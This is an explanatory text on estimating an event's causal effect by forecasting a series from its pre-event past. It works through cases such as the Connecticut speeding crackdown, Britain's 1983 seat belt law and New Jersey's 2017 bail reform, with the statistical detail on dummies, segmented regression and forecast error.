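# Estimating an event's effect by forecasting what would have happened without it

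## How a forecast can stand in for a world without the event

The effect of an event on a series of figures is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the event. Nobody can observe the second. Sometimes a comparison group offers a substitute, such as a neighbouring state that did not pass the same law. Other events affect everyone at once. *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) lists national court rulings, wars and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples. For these, the best evidence of what would have happened otherwise is often the series' own past. An analyst fits a forecasting model to data from before the event, projects the series forward as if the event had not happened, and subtracts the projection from the observed figures. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) calls such techniques forecast-based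 counterfactual methods. They work only if the process behind the figures was stable and predictable.

### Why before and after are not enough

The simplest way to measure an effect is to compare the last figure before the event with the first one after it. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) critiques a well-known case. In 1955, 324 people died in car accidents in Connecticut. On 23 December that year, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers would lose their licence for thirty days after a first speeding conviction. The next year 284 people died, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving forty lives.

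That subtraction relies on an unstated forecast that, without the crackdown, deaths in 1956 would have matched those in 1955. Campbell and Ross plotted nine years of deaths and found this hard to believe. The toll for 1955 was the highest of the nine, and the rise from 1954 to 1955 was more than twice as large as the fall that followed. The state had plausibly acted because the toll was so high. An exceptional year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever a governor does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The fall in 1956 was the largest in the series, but only slightly larger than those of 1952, 1954 and 1958.

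Trends and seasons cause the same problem more predictably. If better roads and medical care are already reducing deaths each year, any law will seem to have saved lives. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) give a seasonal example in *Quasi-Experiments*. From November 1989, a US law required a warning label on alcohol containers, and researchers tracked drinking among pregnant women at a Detroit clinic. Drinking rose every year around the holidays and in summer. If the law had begun in February or September, the usual seasonal fall could have been mistaken for an effect of the label.

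A forecast uses the past pattern of a series to estimate what its value would have been without the event, instead of assuming it would have stayed the same as last time. A model with a trend continues the trend, and a model with seasons bases its February forecast on earlier Februaries. If high values in the series tend to be followed by lower ones, a model that includes this tendency will forecast a fall after a record year.

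Accounting for the earlier trend matters less when that trend was flat. *Interrupted Time Series for Assessing the Causality of Intervention Effects* (Mathes, Röding and colleagues, 2024) discusses a rise in Pennsylvania's cigarette tax in 2004. An interrupted time series compares a series after an event with the continuation of its earlier level and trend, and here the continuation was almost horizontal. A plain before-and-after test estimated that smoking among 18- to 39-year-olds fell by 4.33 percentage points. The interrupted time series showed no clear immediate drop but a decline of 0.27 points a quarter, which gives an average reduction of roughly 4 points over the 29 quarters of later data. The plain test therefore gave a similar average but did not show that the change was gradual.

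### The estimate is the effect plus the forecast's error

Let y(t) be the observed value at date t, and let y0(t) be the no-event path, the values the series would have taken had the event not happened. The forecast origin T is the last date whose data the forecast may use, and the horizon h is the number of periods between T and the date of interest. The counterfactual forecast f(T+h) is a forecast of y0(T+h) from information the event did not affect.

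The true effect is y(T+h) − y0(T+h). Since y0(T+h) is missing, the analyst computes y(T+h) − f(T+h) instead, which is the estimated effect. Adding and subtracting y0(T+h) splits it in two:

y(T+h) − f(T+h) = [y(T+h) − y0(T+h)] + [y0(T+h) − f(T+h)]

estimated effect = true effect + forecast error

Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023) use the same step in *Forecasted Treatment Effects* to show that if the forecast is right on average, so is the estimate of the effect.

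For example, a monthly index might have climbed by about one point a month and stand at 100 in the last month before an event. Three months later the forecast is 103 and the index is at 95, so the estimated effect is −8 points. A before-and-after comparison gives −5, because it leaves out three months of expected growth. If the index would have reached 103 without the event, the event lowered it by 8 points and the forecast error is zero. If growth would have stalled and left the index at 100, the event lowered it by 5 points and the other 3 are forecast error. If the index would have fallen to 95 anyway, the event had no effect and all 8 points are forecast error.

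In all three cases, the observed value is 95 and the forecast is 103. These figures alone can't separate the event's effect from the forecast error, because y0(T+h) enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels out of their sum. An ordinary forecaster can wait a few months and measure the error, but here the event has made y0(T+h) impossible to observe. Confidence in the forecast has to come from other evidence, such as how well the same model forecasts dates on which nothing happened.

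When an event affects thousands of people or firms and the analyst forecasts each one separately, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Botosaru and colleagues therefore care more about forecasts being right on average than about each one being accurate. The errors no longer cancel if an unforeseeable shock hits all the units together after the event, and a single national series has no other units to average over. Cho shows that even ideal conditions do not reveal the true effect for one unit in one period, because the no-event outcome, y0(T+h), includes that period's chance variation. The data can instead identify the gap between the observed value and the *expected* no-event value.

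### From a date to an interval

Menchetti, Cipollini and Mealli (2021), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of an Intervention in a Time Series Setting*, describe the method in three steps. Fit a model to data from before the event, forecast what would have happened without it, and compare the forecast with what did happen. These steps involve several decisions, most of which appear in an early example by Box and Tiao (1975), *Comparison of Forecasts and Actuality*. Box and Tiao asked whether ozone in Azusa, California, had fallen below the level expected without the new car emission standards that took effect at the end of 1970.

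The event's date should come from outside the data. A long series contains chance jumps, and Shadish and colleagues warn that an analyst free to choose the date can end up matching it to the largest one. The right date is not always obvious. After the alcohol label law took effect, shops kept selling old bottles, and drinking appeared to change about seven months later. Some delay was to be expected, but not necessarily one of seven months. Where people knew of a policy in advance, *Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs* (Miratrix, 2020) suggests using an earlier date, such as when officials first planned the policy.

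The analyst chooses a **training window**, the stretch of earlier data used to fit the model. Box and Tiao's window was 180 months, from January 1956 to December 1970. Botosaru and colleagues explain that a longer window makes estimates more precise but raises the risk of including years when the series behaved differently. Mathes and colleagues ask for at least three measurements before the event and three after it, or three for each season in a seasonal series, and add that most studies need more. Shadish and colleagues report that 100 observations is the usual figure for working out how each value depends on earlier ones, though they use shorter series themselves.

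The ozone model started from the same month a year earlier and corrected for recent forecast errors. Once the analyst has fitted such a model to the training window, they must not give it any outcome from after T, either to re-estimate its parameters or as an input. The second mistake is easy to overlook because many models forecast each month partly from the month before. If the event lowers January's figure, that figure belongs to the world with the event, as Miratrix explains. Using it to forecast February would lower the forecast and hide part of the effect. The analyst has to use a forecast or simulated value for January instead. The result is a multi-step forecast, which generally becomes less certain as the horizon grows.

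Box and Tiao forecast the 24 months after December 1970, and most of the observed values fell below the forecasts. Subtracting each forecast from the observed value gives an estimated effect for that date. Menchetti and colleagues also add these estimates up into a cumulative effect, or average them over the period.

The observed value is known, so all the uncertainty in the estimated effect comes from the forecast. In the index example, if the forecast has a standard error of 3 and normally distributed errors, the 95% interval for the effect is −8 ± 1.96 × 3, or about −14 to −2. Equivalently, the 95% prediction interval for the index without the event runs from about 97 to 109, and the observed value of 95 lies below it.

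The standard error has to cover both uncertainty about the model's parameters and the month-to-month scatter the index would have shown without the event. If covering both raised it from 3 to 5, the interval would run from about −18 to +2 and include zero. Even a careful interval usually assumes that its one chosen specification is correct. Cho objects to this standard practice because many curves can fit the same past and then diverge.

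In the ozone case, a test on all 24 errors together came out close to the 5% threshold, meaning that errors that large would occur about one time in twenty if nothing had changed. Ozone is worst in summer, and about twice as many cars would carry the new devices in the second year as in the first, so Box and Tiao then tried a fall confined to the summer months and twice as large in the second summer. This fitted the data well. A change in the model's own parameters, with no fall in level, also fitted, but less well. They settled on the summer explanation because the parameter changes added little once it was in place. In the journal version, *Comparison of Forecast and Actuality* (1976), they present the example partly as a lesson in how hard it can be to tell rival explanations of a change apart.

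### Conditions for a causal reading

A gap between forecast and outcome shows that something departed from the old pattern. Five further conditions must hold before the gap can be called the effect of the event. Menchetti and colleagues studied an Italian supermarket chain that permanently cut the price of 707 of its own products in October 2018, and a similar shop can illustrate all five conditions.

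- No anticipation: behaviour before the forecast origin must not already reflect the event. If the shop advertises a price cut a week ahead, customers hold off buying, and a forecast that starts from that week's poor sales comes out too low.
- A stable no-event process: the pattern in the training window would have continued over the whole horizon. If a new housing estate next door is about to fill up, sales will outgrow the old pattern with or without a price cut.
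- No concurrent event: nothing else moves the series at about the same time. If a rival shop burns down in the week of the price cut, its customers' purchases will look like a response to the lower price.
- Untouched predictors: the event must not change any variable that feeds the forecast. A forecast of biscuit sales from the number of people entering the shop goes wrong if cheap biscuits are what bring them in.
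- Unchanged measurement: a figure must mean the same thing before and after. If the new prices arrive together with a till that counts a multipack as three packets, sales rise on paper only.

The wording of the first condition has caused some confusion. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) notes that, taken literally, it rules out a later event affecting earlier outcomes, which is impossible anyway. The actual concern is that people may react before the event because they expect it. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) recommends dating a law from its proposal or passage, and checking for early reactions by choosing a still earlier, made-up date and estimating an "effect" between the two. Using an earlier date lengthens the forecast horizon, and the estimate then includes the effect of the announcement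 as well as that of the law.

In Cho's formal treatment, the assumptions about stability, concurrent events and measurement come down to one requirement, that the relation between the predictors and the expected no-event outcome stay the same after the event. This requirement fails when a factor that was constant throughout the training window begins to change. A systematic change in recording practice also violates it, but random measurement noise only widens the scatter. The requirement applies to every date in the forecast, so *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) excludes later shocks as well as simultaneous ones. This is a reason to trust short horizons more than long ones, in addition to the growth of ordinary forecast error.

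Predictors that come from the calendar, such as holidays and days of the week, are safe to use because the event can't change them, but others need care. Menchetti and colleagues wanted to use price to forecast sales, but the supermarket chain's new policy had changed it. For the chain's own brands, they held the price constant at its last value before the cut, reasoning that this was the most likely price without the policy.

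Reforms often bring new record-keeping, so changes in measurement deserve more suspicion than they tend to get. Campbell and Ross cite Prussia, where recorded suicides jumped by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from the local police.

Mathes and colleagues state that nobody can test whether the earlier trend would have continued. An analyst can still look for signs that it would not have. If beer sales also fall after a tax on alcopops (sweet ready-mixed alcoholic drinks) is introduced, something else, perhaps a health campaign, probably contributed. An analyst can also help correct the forecast with a control series, which moves with the series under study but is not affected by the event. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that the control must respond to the concurrent events that threaten the comparison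 but not to the event itself.

### Where the approach came from

Researchers in three fields arrived at versions of this method. In social science, Donald Campbell and his co-authors developed the interrupted time series in the 1960s for reforms that researchers could not assign at random. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) counts such designs among the efforts to apply the logic of laboratory experiments outside the laboratory.

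In finance, an event study measures how an economic event affects the value of firms (MacKinlay, 1997). The analyst estimates the return a share would normally have earned and treats the difference between the actual return and that estimate as the event's effect. An early example is a 1969 paper by Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll on how share prices adjust to new information. Finance has a large advantage because the price in a rational market should reflect news at once, so the forecast need only reach a few days ahead.

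Box and Tiao developed intervention analysis, a statistical method that fits a single model to data from before and after the event and includes a term for the event, often a dummy variable that switches from 0 to 1. They saw comparing forecasts with what actually happened as a simpler and more intuitive companion to this method, and expected the two to give similar answers when the period after the event is short. Menchetti and colleagues complain that researchers in the intervention analysis tradition never defined the causal effect they were estimating or stated the assumptions behind it.

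## The British seat belt law of 1983: a dummy variable or a forecast

From 31 January 1983, drivers and front-seat passengers in Britain's cars and light vans had to wear a seat belt. An analyst can estimate the law's effect with a single model that includes a dummy variable for the law or with a forecast from earlier data, the two methods that Box and Tiao compared. These methods are the same calculation in a linear regression with a separate dummy for each month after the law. If one dummy covers all those months, the calculations differ and can give different estimates.

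### The law and the figures

Parliament passed the law for a three-year trial, so in January 1986 both Houses had to vote on whether to keep it. According to the minister's speech in UK Parliament's *Seat Belts*, no more than 40% of drivers and front-seat passengers wore belts up to the end of 1982, and about 95% did as soon as the law took effect. Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991) puts the later figure at over 90% and describes the British law as the most favourable case for evaluation among more than 70 such laws. The change was large and sudden, it affected over 16 million cars, and observers monitored belt use at 55 sites before and after.

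The Department of Transport published its own analysis. Because the subject was contentious, it also asked two statisticians at the London School of Economics, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent one. In *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, Harvey and Durbin (1986) used monthly figures to estimate how casualty rates had changed for several groups of road users.

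Statisticians still practise on these data. R Documentation's *Road Casualties in Great Britain 1969–84* lists monthly totals of car drivers, front-seat passengers and rear-seat passengers killed or seriously injured, along with the distance driven, the price of petrol and a column that is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The series covers 192 months, and the law was in force for the last 23.

### A drifting level and a dummy for the law

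Harvey and Durbin used a structural time series model, which splits a series into parts that each have a plain meaning:

y(t) = μ(t) + γ(t) + β·x(t) + λ·w(t) + ε(t)

Here μ(t) is the underlying level, γ(t) is the seasonal pattern, x(t) is a predictor such as the petrol price, and ε(t) is the random variation in each month. The event dummy w(t) is 0 up to January 1983 and 1 from February onward, and its coefficient λ measures the shift in the series.

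A structural model lets the level and the seasonal pattern drift, whereas an ordinary regression would make the level a constant or a straight line and give every January the same seasonal effect. Each month's level equals the previous month's level plus a slope and a small random change, and the slope and the seasonal pattern can change in the same way. The analyst estimates from the data how much each part drifts. *The SSM Toolbox for Matlab* (2007) sets out a simpler version for the drivers, with a drifting level but no slope, and starts the step in month 170 (February 1983).

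The drift affects which months determine λ. Suppose the model has no season, slope or predictors. If the level never drifts, λ is the average after the law minus the average before it, and a month in 1969 counts as much as one in 1982. If the level drifts and there is no scatter around it, λ is the February 1983 figure minus the January 1983 figure, because every other monthly change reflects drift alone. Most estimates fall between these extremes and rely mainly on months near the event.

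Box and Tiao's intervention analysis used a different family of models, called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). These models usually remove trend and seasonal patterns by subtracting an earlier value from each value, then predict what is left from recent values and recent errors. Harvey and Durbin compared the merits of structural and ARIMA models. *Intervention Time Series Analysis of Crime Rates*, by Vujić and Koopman, also considered structural models as an alternative to ARIMA in studying Virginia's abolition of parole for felonies committed on or after 1 January 1995.

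The table gives Harvey and Durbin's main estimates, as Science Serving Society reports them. If the casualty figures are in natural logarithms, a coefficient λ of −0.26 multiplies casualties by about 0.77, the 23% fall in the first row.

| Road users | Covered by the law | Killed or seriously injured | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | Yes | −23% | −18% |
| Front-seat passengers | Yes | −30% | −25% |
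| Rear-seat passengers | No | +3% | +27% |
| Pedestrians | No | −0.5% | +8% |
| Cyclists | No | +5% | +13% |

In *Trial Goes Full Circle*, Blakemore quotes the statisticians' summary, which also includes a 20% fall for drivers of light goods vehicles and a 22% fall for their passengers.

Cruder methods give similar estimates for the people the law covered. Harvey and Durbin's estimates average a 20% fall in deaths across drivers and front-seat passengers. Simply comparing deaths in eleven months before the law with deaths in eleven months after it gives a 23% fall. The effect was large and immediate, so the choice of model mattered little for these groups.

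### The rear seats as a check

Rear-seat passengers travel in the same cars as the people in front, so a mild winter, more expensive petrol or fewer drunk drivers should reduce casualties in both rows. In 1983 the law covered only the front row. Serious casualties there fell by 23% to 30% while those in the back barely changed, which suggests a cause specific to the front seats.

The figures for deaths are harder to explain. The 27% rise among rear-seat passengers was highly significant, and the rises among pedestrians and cyclists were of borderline significance. John Adams, of University College London, attributed such rises to risk compensation, arguing that drivers who feel safer in a belt drive less carefully and so endanger everyone else. Harvey and Durbin accepted that deaths had risen among people the law did not cover, but could not say why. They were reluctant to blame changed driving,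 partly because more dangerous driving should also have raised serious injuries among these groups, and those had not clearly risen.

Another explanation is that passengers who disliked belts moved to the back. The Earl of Caithness, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, gave this as a likely reason (UK Parliament, 1986). Science Serving Society cites supporting data from Jones (1986) and adds an argument based on belt effectiveness. If severe crashes had risen by 27%, then for every 100 drivers who died before the law, 127 would have died after it with no change in belt use. Only 82 did, so the extra belt use would have had to prevent 35% of those deaths. With belt use rising from 40% to 90%, the chapter's simpler formula implies that a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by about 55%, compared with the chapter's own estimate of 41%.

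If passengers did move to the back, the law affected the rear seats too, which makes them a flawed comparison. Passengers moving to the back would raise casualties there and lower them in front even if belts did nothing, so the 30% fall for front-seat passengers is open to some doubt. The 23% fall for drivers is more reliable evidence, because every moving car still has a driver.

### What else changed in 1983

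Science Serving Society describes the discussion printed after Harvey and Durbin's paper as unusually blunt. In the public debate of January 1986, critics questioned the figures. Ivan Lawrence, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that the official category of serious injury ran from a broken finger to total paralysis, so the evidence on deaths was more reliable. He also asked why the Department had credited the whole saving in casualties to belts when a campaign against drink-driving, with new breath-testing machines, had begun in the same year as the law.

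The second objection applies to every event dummy. The law dummy is a column of zeros and ones that records only dates, so its coefficient absorbs the effect of anything else that changed casualties from February 1983 onwards. A forecast from earlier data has the same weakness.

Broughton (1990), in *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data*, shows how closely the belt law overlapped with other rule changes. The Act that made belts compulsory also limited learner motorcyclists to engines of 125 cc from 1 February 1983, one day after the belt law took effect. In monthly data, the dummies for these two rules are identical. A regression on total casualties can estimate the sum of their coefficients, but any split of that sum fits equally well. New drink-driving rules followed on 6 May. Their dummy differs from the belt dummy in only about three months, which Broughton found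 too few to separate the two effects reliably.

Broughton needed other information to separate the effects. Drink-driving is concentrated between 10 pm and 4 am, so an extra fall in casualties during those hours, compared with the rest of the day, could measure the effect of the drink-driving rules. This assumes that the belt and motorcycle rules worked equally well by day and by night. Broughton used daytime casualties among motorcyclists to measure the effect of the engine limit, and attributed the remaining effect to seat belts.

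By this estimate, the Act's measures prevented 11,400 deaths and serious injuries in the first year. The drink-driving rules account for 2,510 of them, the motorcycle rule for 2,760 and belts for 6,120. Uncertainty grows with each subtraction, so the 90% interval for belts is wide, from 2,750 to 9,260. For deaths alone, the estimate for belts is 372 deaths prevented, and the interval includes zero.

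Lawrence's suspicion was therefore partly right, since nearly half of the total reduction came from other measures. The estimates for car occupants are less affected, because the drink-driving rules explain only about 2,000 of the drop of 10,500 in occupants killed or seriously injured.

### The shape of the effect

A step dummy, which is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, assumes that the whole effect arrives at once and never changes. An effect that is brief, fades or builds up needs a variable with a different shape. A pulse is 1 in a single month and 0 otherwise, and a ramp rises by the same amount every month.

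Box and Tiao's 1975 work on intervention analysis covers all these shapes with one equation, called a transfer function:

effect(t) = δ·effect(t−1) + ω·w(t)

The parameter ω is the effect in the first month, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of each month's effect that carries over to the next. The input w(t) is either a pulse or a step. The table shows the effect when ω is −10.

| Shape | Input | δ | Effect in the first four months | Later |
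|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Pulse | 0 | −10, 0, 0, 0 | No effect |
| Fading | Pulse | 0.5 | −10, −5, −2.5, −1.25 | Dies away |
| Step | Step | 0 | −10, −10, −10, −10 | Stays at −10 |
| Gradual build-up | Step | 0.5 | −10, −15, −17.5, −18.75 | Approaches −20 |
| Ramp | Step | 1 | −10, −20, −30, −40 | Keeps growing |

When the effect builds up gradually, the long-run effect is ω/(1 − δ), which here is −10/0.5 = −20. An analyst who took ω as the full effect would report −10, half the long-run effect.

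A step suits the British law because belt use jumped almost immediately, but it is less suitable in other places. Science Serving Society describes a common American pattern in which belt use climbs before the law because of publicity, peaks just after it, then settles below the peak but above the old level. A step plus a fading pulse would describe this better. In *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988) applied Box and Tiao's method to monthly deaths in the first eight US states with belt laws.

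Belt use in Britain was already rising in January 1983. A step that begins in February treats January as a normal month, which makes the estimated change slightly too small. The plain count of deaths avoided this problem by leaving January out, and the forecasting example in R Documentation avoids it by fitting its model to data up to December 1982.

### Segmented regression and its misread coefficient

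Health researchers often use a simpler model, called segmented regression. It fits one straight line before the event and another after it:

y = b0 + b1·time + b2·post + b3·time-since-event

The variable "post" is a step dummy. "Time-since-event" is 0 before the event and at the first observation after it, then counts up from 1. In this form, b1 is the earlier trend, b2 is the immediate change in level and b3 is the change in slope. The estimated effect k periods after the first post-event observation is b2 + b3·k.

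Many researchers use a similar version that multiplies "post" by the time since the *study* began. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, show that the two versions fit identical lines but give b2 different meanings. In the second version, b2 is the gap between the pre-event and post-event lines at the start of the study, perhaps years before the event. The immediate effect is b2 + b3·d, where d is the time from the start of the study to the event. Wang and colleagues list several published papers that misread b2 as the immediate effect.

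Their example is Sicily's ban on smoking in indoor public places, which began in January 2005. With 36 months of data before the ban and 22 after, they estimated that the monthly rate of acute coronary episodes immediately fell by 0.25 per 1,000, with a standard error of 0.08. In the second version, b2 was −0.29 with a standard error of 0.22. The two estimates are close because the slope hardly changed, but only the first is clearly different from zero, so a researcher who read the wrong coefficient might have reported no immediate effect.

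A smaller problem is the choice of which period to number 0. nickchk's *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series* sets time to 0 in the last period before the event. The coefficient b2 then depends on extending the post-event curve back one period, to before the event. In simulated unemployment data with a built-in jump of 10 percentage points, b2 came out at 10.7 because the post-event curve was steep enough for one extra month to matter.

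nickchk's remedy is to take the model's prediction for the first period after the event and subtract its prediction for the last period before. This gives 10.0, but it measures the change between two periods, which includes one period of ordinary trend. The estimated effect, as the observed value minus a forecast for the *same* date, leaves that trend out. With straight lines it is b2 + b3 under nickchk's dating, instead of b1 + b2 + b3. The simulated trend before the event was almost flat, so the two differ by only about 0.1 points, but a steep earlier trend would separate them.

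Segmented regression implicitly makes a forecast. In Wang and colleagues' formulas, b0 and b1 depend only on data from before the event, so extending the first line forward gives a counterfactual forecast from the training window. b2 and b3 describe the straight line that best fits the gaps between that forecast and the observed values.

### One dummy for every month

Salkever's *The use of dummy variables to compute predictions, prediction errors* (1976) took this further by using dummies to obtain the forecast errors themselves. The analyst gives every post-event observation its own dummy, which for the seat belt law means 23 dummies, one for each month from February 1983 to December 1984.

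Let x(t) be the predictors in month t, such as a constant, a trend and the month of the year, and let b be their coefficients. Let g(t) be the coefficient on the dummy for month t. Least squares chooses b and all the g(t) to make this total as small as possible:

sum over months before the event of [y(t) − x(t)·b]² + sum over months after it of [y(t) − x(t)·b − g(t)]²

Whatever value b takes, the analyst can make every term in the second sum zero by setting g(t) = y(t) − x(t)·b. The months after the event therefore cannot influence b. The best b is the one that minimises the first sum, which is exactly the estimate from pre-event data alone. Each dummy's coefficient is then

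g(t) = y(t) − x(t)·b = observed value − counterfactual forecast

which is the estimated effect for that month.

The standard errors match too. With n months before the event, m after it and p predictors, the full regression has n + m observations and p + m coefficients. That leaves n − p degrees of freedom, the same as in the pre-event regression. The dummies fit the later months perfectly, so the sum of squared residuals is also the same, and so is the estimated variance of the scatter, s². The variance that the regression reports for g(t) is

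s²·[1 + x(t)(X′X)⁻¹x(t)′]

where X holds the predictors for the months before the event. The 1 stands for the scatter in month t itself, and the other term for uncertainty about b. This is the standard formula for the variance of a forecast error. An ordinary regression printout therefore contains the whole analysis, with an estimated effect and a standard error for each month. An analyst who wants the average effect also needs the covariances between the dummies, because an error in b pushes all the forecasts off together.

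Gagales, in *The Use of Dummy in Econometric Forecasting*, gives a proof for a single observation and an example that shows why the second term matters. Gagales fitted an equation for the demand for money in Greece to annual data for 1966–81 and used a dummy to measure its error for 1982, which was 5.3%. That is about three times the equation's ordinary scatter of about 1.7%, and a test based only on that scatter rejects the equation at the 1% level. A test that also allows for uncertainty about the coefficients, which was large because there were so few years of data, implies a standard error of about 2.5% and gives only a marginal result.

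The same test extends to several months at once. The analyst compares the regression's fit with and without all the dummies to test whether every effect is zero. This is a version of the Chow test. Gagales warns that a significant result can also mean that the original equation was wrong, especially if the predictors have moved outside their earlier range.

A bad predictor can still bias the estimated effect when Salkever's dummies are used. If x(t) includes last month's casualties, the dummy coefficients equal one-step forecast errors, which understate a lasting effect.

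### Where a single step parts company with the forecast

Replacing the 23 dummies with one step dummy forces the effect to be the same in every month. The second sum can no longer be zero, so least squares also adjusts b to fit the later months better. Data from after the event therefore influence the estimate of what would have happened without it.

For example, suppose an index is 10 in each of the four months before an event and then 9, 8, 7 and 6 in the four months after it. A forecast from the earlier data stays at 10, so the estimated effects are −1, −2, −3 and −4, which average −2.5. A regression with one straight trend and a step dummy gives a trend of −0.5 a month and a step of −0.5. Its trend is fitted to both periods, so it absorbs most of the decline, even though the index was flat before the event.

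The error can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. The Department of Transport's 1985 report used a straight trend with a step dummy and estimated that pedestrian casualties had risen by 4% to 7% when belts became compulsory, which seemed to support risk compensation. Broughton replaced the straight line with a quadratic spline, a smooth curve made of joined parabolas, and the rise was no longer significant. Pedestrian casualties had been rising and falling for years, and the estimated step included part of that movement.

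When the effect is roughly constant, a single step still has the advantage of giving one estimate instead of 23 noisy ones, and it uses all the data to estimate the seasonal pattern. SAS's *Limitations of Intervention Predictors* recommends steps for series in which the seasonal pattern and the scatter stay the same while the level changes. A step is reasonable for drivers and front-seat passengers in Britain, whose belt use jumped and stayed high. An analyst can check this by fitting a separate dummy for each of the 23 months and looking for a drift in the coefficients.

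Estimating the step requires data from after the event, because the law dummy is zero throughout the training window and any coefficient would fit that data equally well. In the two R Documentation examples, the forecasting model has no law variable, and the regression that includes one uses the whole series to 1984. Forecasting requires no assumption about the shape of the effect, which appears in the differences between the observed and forecast values after the event.

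### Dummies for earlier shocks

Dummies can also be used within the forecasting approach to account for shocks in the training window that could distort the forecast. *fastcpd* (2024), a program that searches for dates when the behaviour of a series changes, finds two such dates in the British driver data, one in 1983 and one in 1973–74, well inside the training window. The oil crisis is a more likely cause of the earlier change than compulsory helmets on two-wheeled vehicles, which the accompanying paper suggests as a possible link, because helmets do not protect people in cars. Science Serving Society names the Arab oil embargo as the kind of disruption that can change casualties by as much as the belt law did.

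A model without a term for such a shock may fit it as part of a trend or as ordinary scatter. If eleven months of a series are near 100 and a strike pushes the twelfth down to 40, a forecast based on the average will be about 95. A pulse dummy for the strike month brings the forecast back to about 100. This follows from Salkever's result, since an observation with its own dummy has no influence on the other coefficients. SAS likewise describes a point dummy as removing that observation from the analysis.

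Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, build this into a forecasting package for R. Its main purpose is to predict the effect of a new shock before any outcome is available. It estimates the effect of each comparable past shock in other series, using a dummy that assumes a constant effect, and adds a weighted average of these effects to the forecast. The analyst can also mark earlier events in the series of interest as a point, a window of several months or a step. The package estimates a coefficient for each from the training window and sets their dummies to zero after the forecast origin, so that the old shocks do not carry over into the forecast.

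Setting the dummy to zero is right for a shock that has ended, such as a strike, but it can be badly wrong for a change that is still in force at the forecast origin. An analyst who models such a change with a step should keep the dummy at 1. Suppose an index stood at 100 until an earlier reform lowered it permanently to 90, and it falls to 80 after the event under study. If the reform's dummy stays at 1, the forecast is 90 and the estimated effect is −10. If the dummy is set to zero, the forecast returns to 100 and the estimated effect doubles to −20.

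Marking shocks also narrows the prediction interval, because those months no longer add to the estimated scatter. If an analyst marks every month that the model fits poorly, the forecast will look very precise. But the interval then doesn't allow for further shocks, and if the training window had two in fourteen years, another could easily occur during the forecast period.

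## New Jersey's bail reform of 2017: how forecast error grows with the horizon

On 1 January 2017, New Jersey almost entirely stopped making people pay bail to stay out of jail before trial. Because the change covered the whole state at once, Miratrix estimated its effect by forecasting from New Jersey's own past. He used the same method for Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which had changed its bail practices in 2014. Both forecasts had to extend more than a year ahead. The error that builds up over that time depends mainly on how much of one month's departure from the trend carries over into the next.

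### The reform and the arrest figures

A New Jersey police officer who arrests someone can send them home with a summons, which sets a court date, or seek a warrant, which can lead to jail. Since the reform, a risk score calculated from nine items in the person's criminal history has helped police make that choice and judges decide whom to release.

Miratrix studied the monthly number of warrant arrests, which rises in summer and falls in winter. The model has a straight trend, terms for the quarters of the year and the month's average temperature. A bail reform can't change the weather, so the analyst can safely use temperatures recorded after it. Around this pattern, the model allows a deviation u(t) that carries over from month to month:

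u(t) = φ·u(t−1) + w(t)

Here w(t) is a new random shock each month, and φ (phi) is the share of last month's deviation that remains. This is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Miratrix estimated φ at 0.69, so if one month has 100 more warrant arrests than the pattern predicts, the next tends to have 69 more than predicted.

Ordinary regression can fit this model if the analyst includes the previous month's outcome as a predictor. That outcome also reflects the previous month's weather and season, so Miratrix adds the previous month's predictors to remove those effects and leave only the deviation.

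The main results appear in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019), a report for MDRC, a research organisation that evaluates social policy. The report uses records of about 1.8 million arrests from January 2009 to December 2017. Its training window stops at June 2016, because some counties then began to pilot parts of the reform and staff began training for it. Miratrix's paper likewise sets the forecast origin eight months before the launch. July 2017 was the seventh month of the reform, but its horizon from the June 2016 origin is 13 months.

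For July 2017, Anderson and colleagues forecast 17,444 arrests without the reform. There were actually 15,264, or 12.5% fewer. Warrants made up 25.6% of these arrests, compared with a forecast of 31.8%. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives roughly 3,900 warrant arrests, while the earlier pattern would have led to about 5,500.

The fall in total arrests may have another cause. Police in Newark were cutting back on stop-and-frisk searches at about the same time, and the fall was concentrated in minor offences such as loitering. When Anderson and colleagues left out Newark's county, the fall was somewhat smaller but followed the same pattern. They therefore based their later estimates on serious charges, whose number had barely changed. Warrants made up 43.3% of these, against a forecast of 51.3%. The gap shrank in the second half of 2017, possibly because the state attorney general had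 lowered the risk score at which police could seek a warrant.

### Simulating the months without a reform

The Mecklenburg model is simpler, so its forecast is easy to follow step by step. In June 2014 the county adopted the same risk score, along with other changes meant to reduce unnecessary detention. The outcome is the percentage of arrests that led to bail or detention. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, used a training window from January 2012 to May 2014. These 29 months were too few to estimate a seasonal pattern, so Miratrix used only a trend and the previous month's value:

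y(t) = 45 − 0.12·t + 0.26·y(t−1) + w(t)

The last value before the reform, at t = 0, was 60.1%. With no shocks, the forecast for the first month is 45 − 0.12 + 0.26 × 60.1, or about 60.5%. The analyst uses that forecast, not the observed value for the first month, to forecast the second month, and repeats this for each later month. The forecasts soon fall by a steady 0.12/(1 − 0.26), or about 0.16 percentage points a month, and reach about 58% in month 18.

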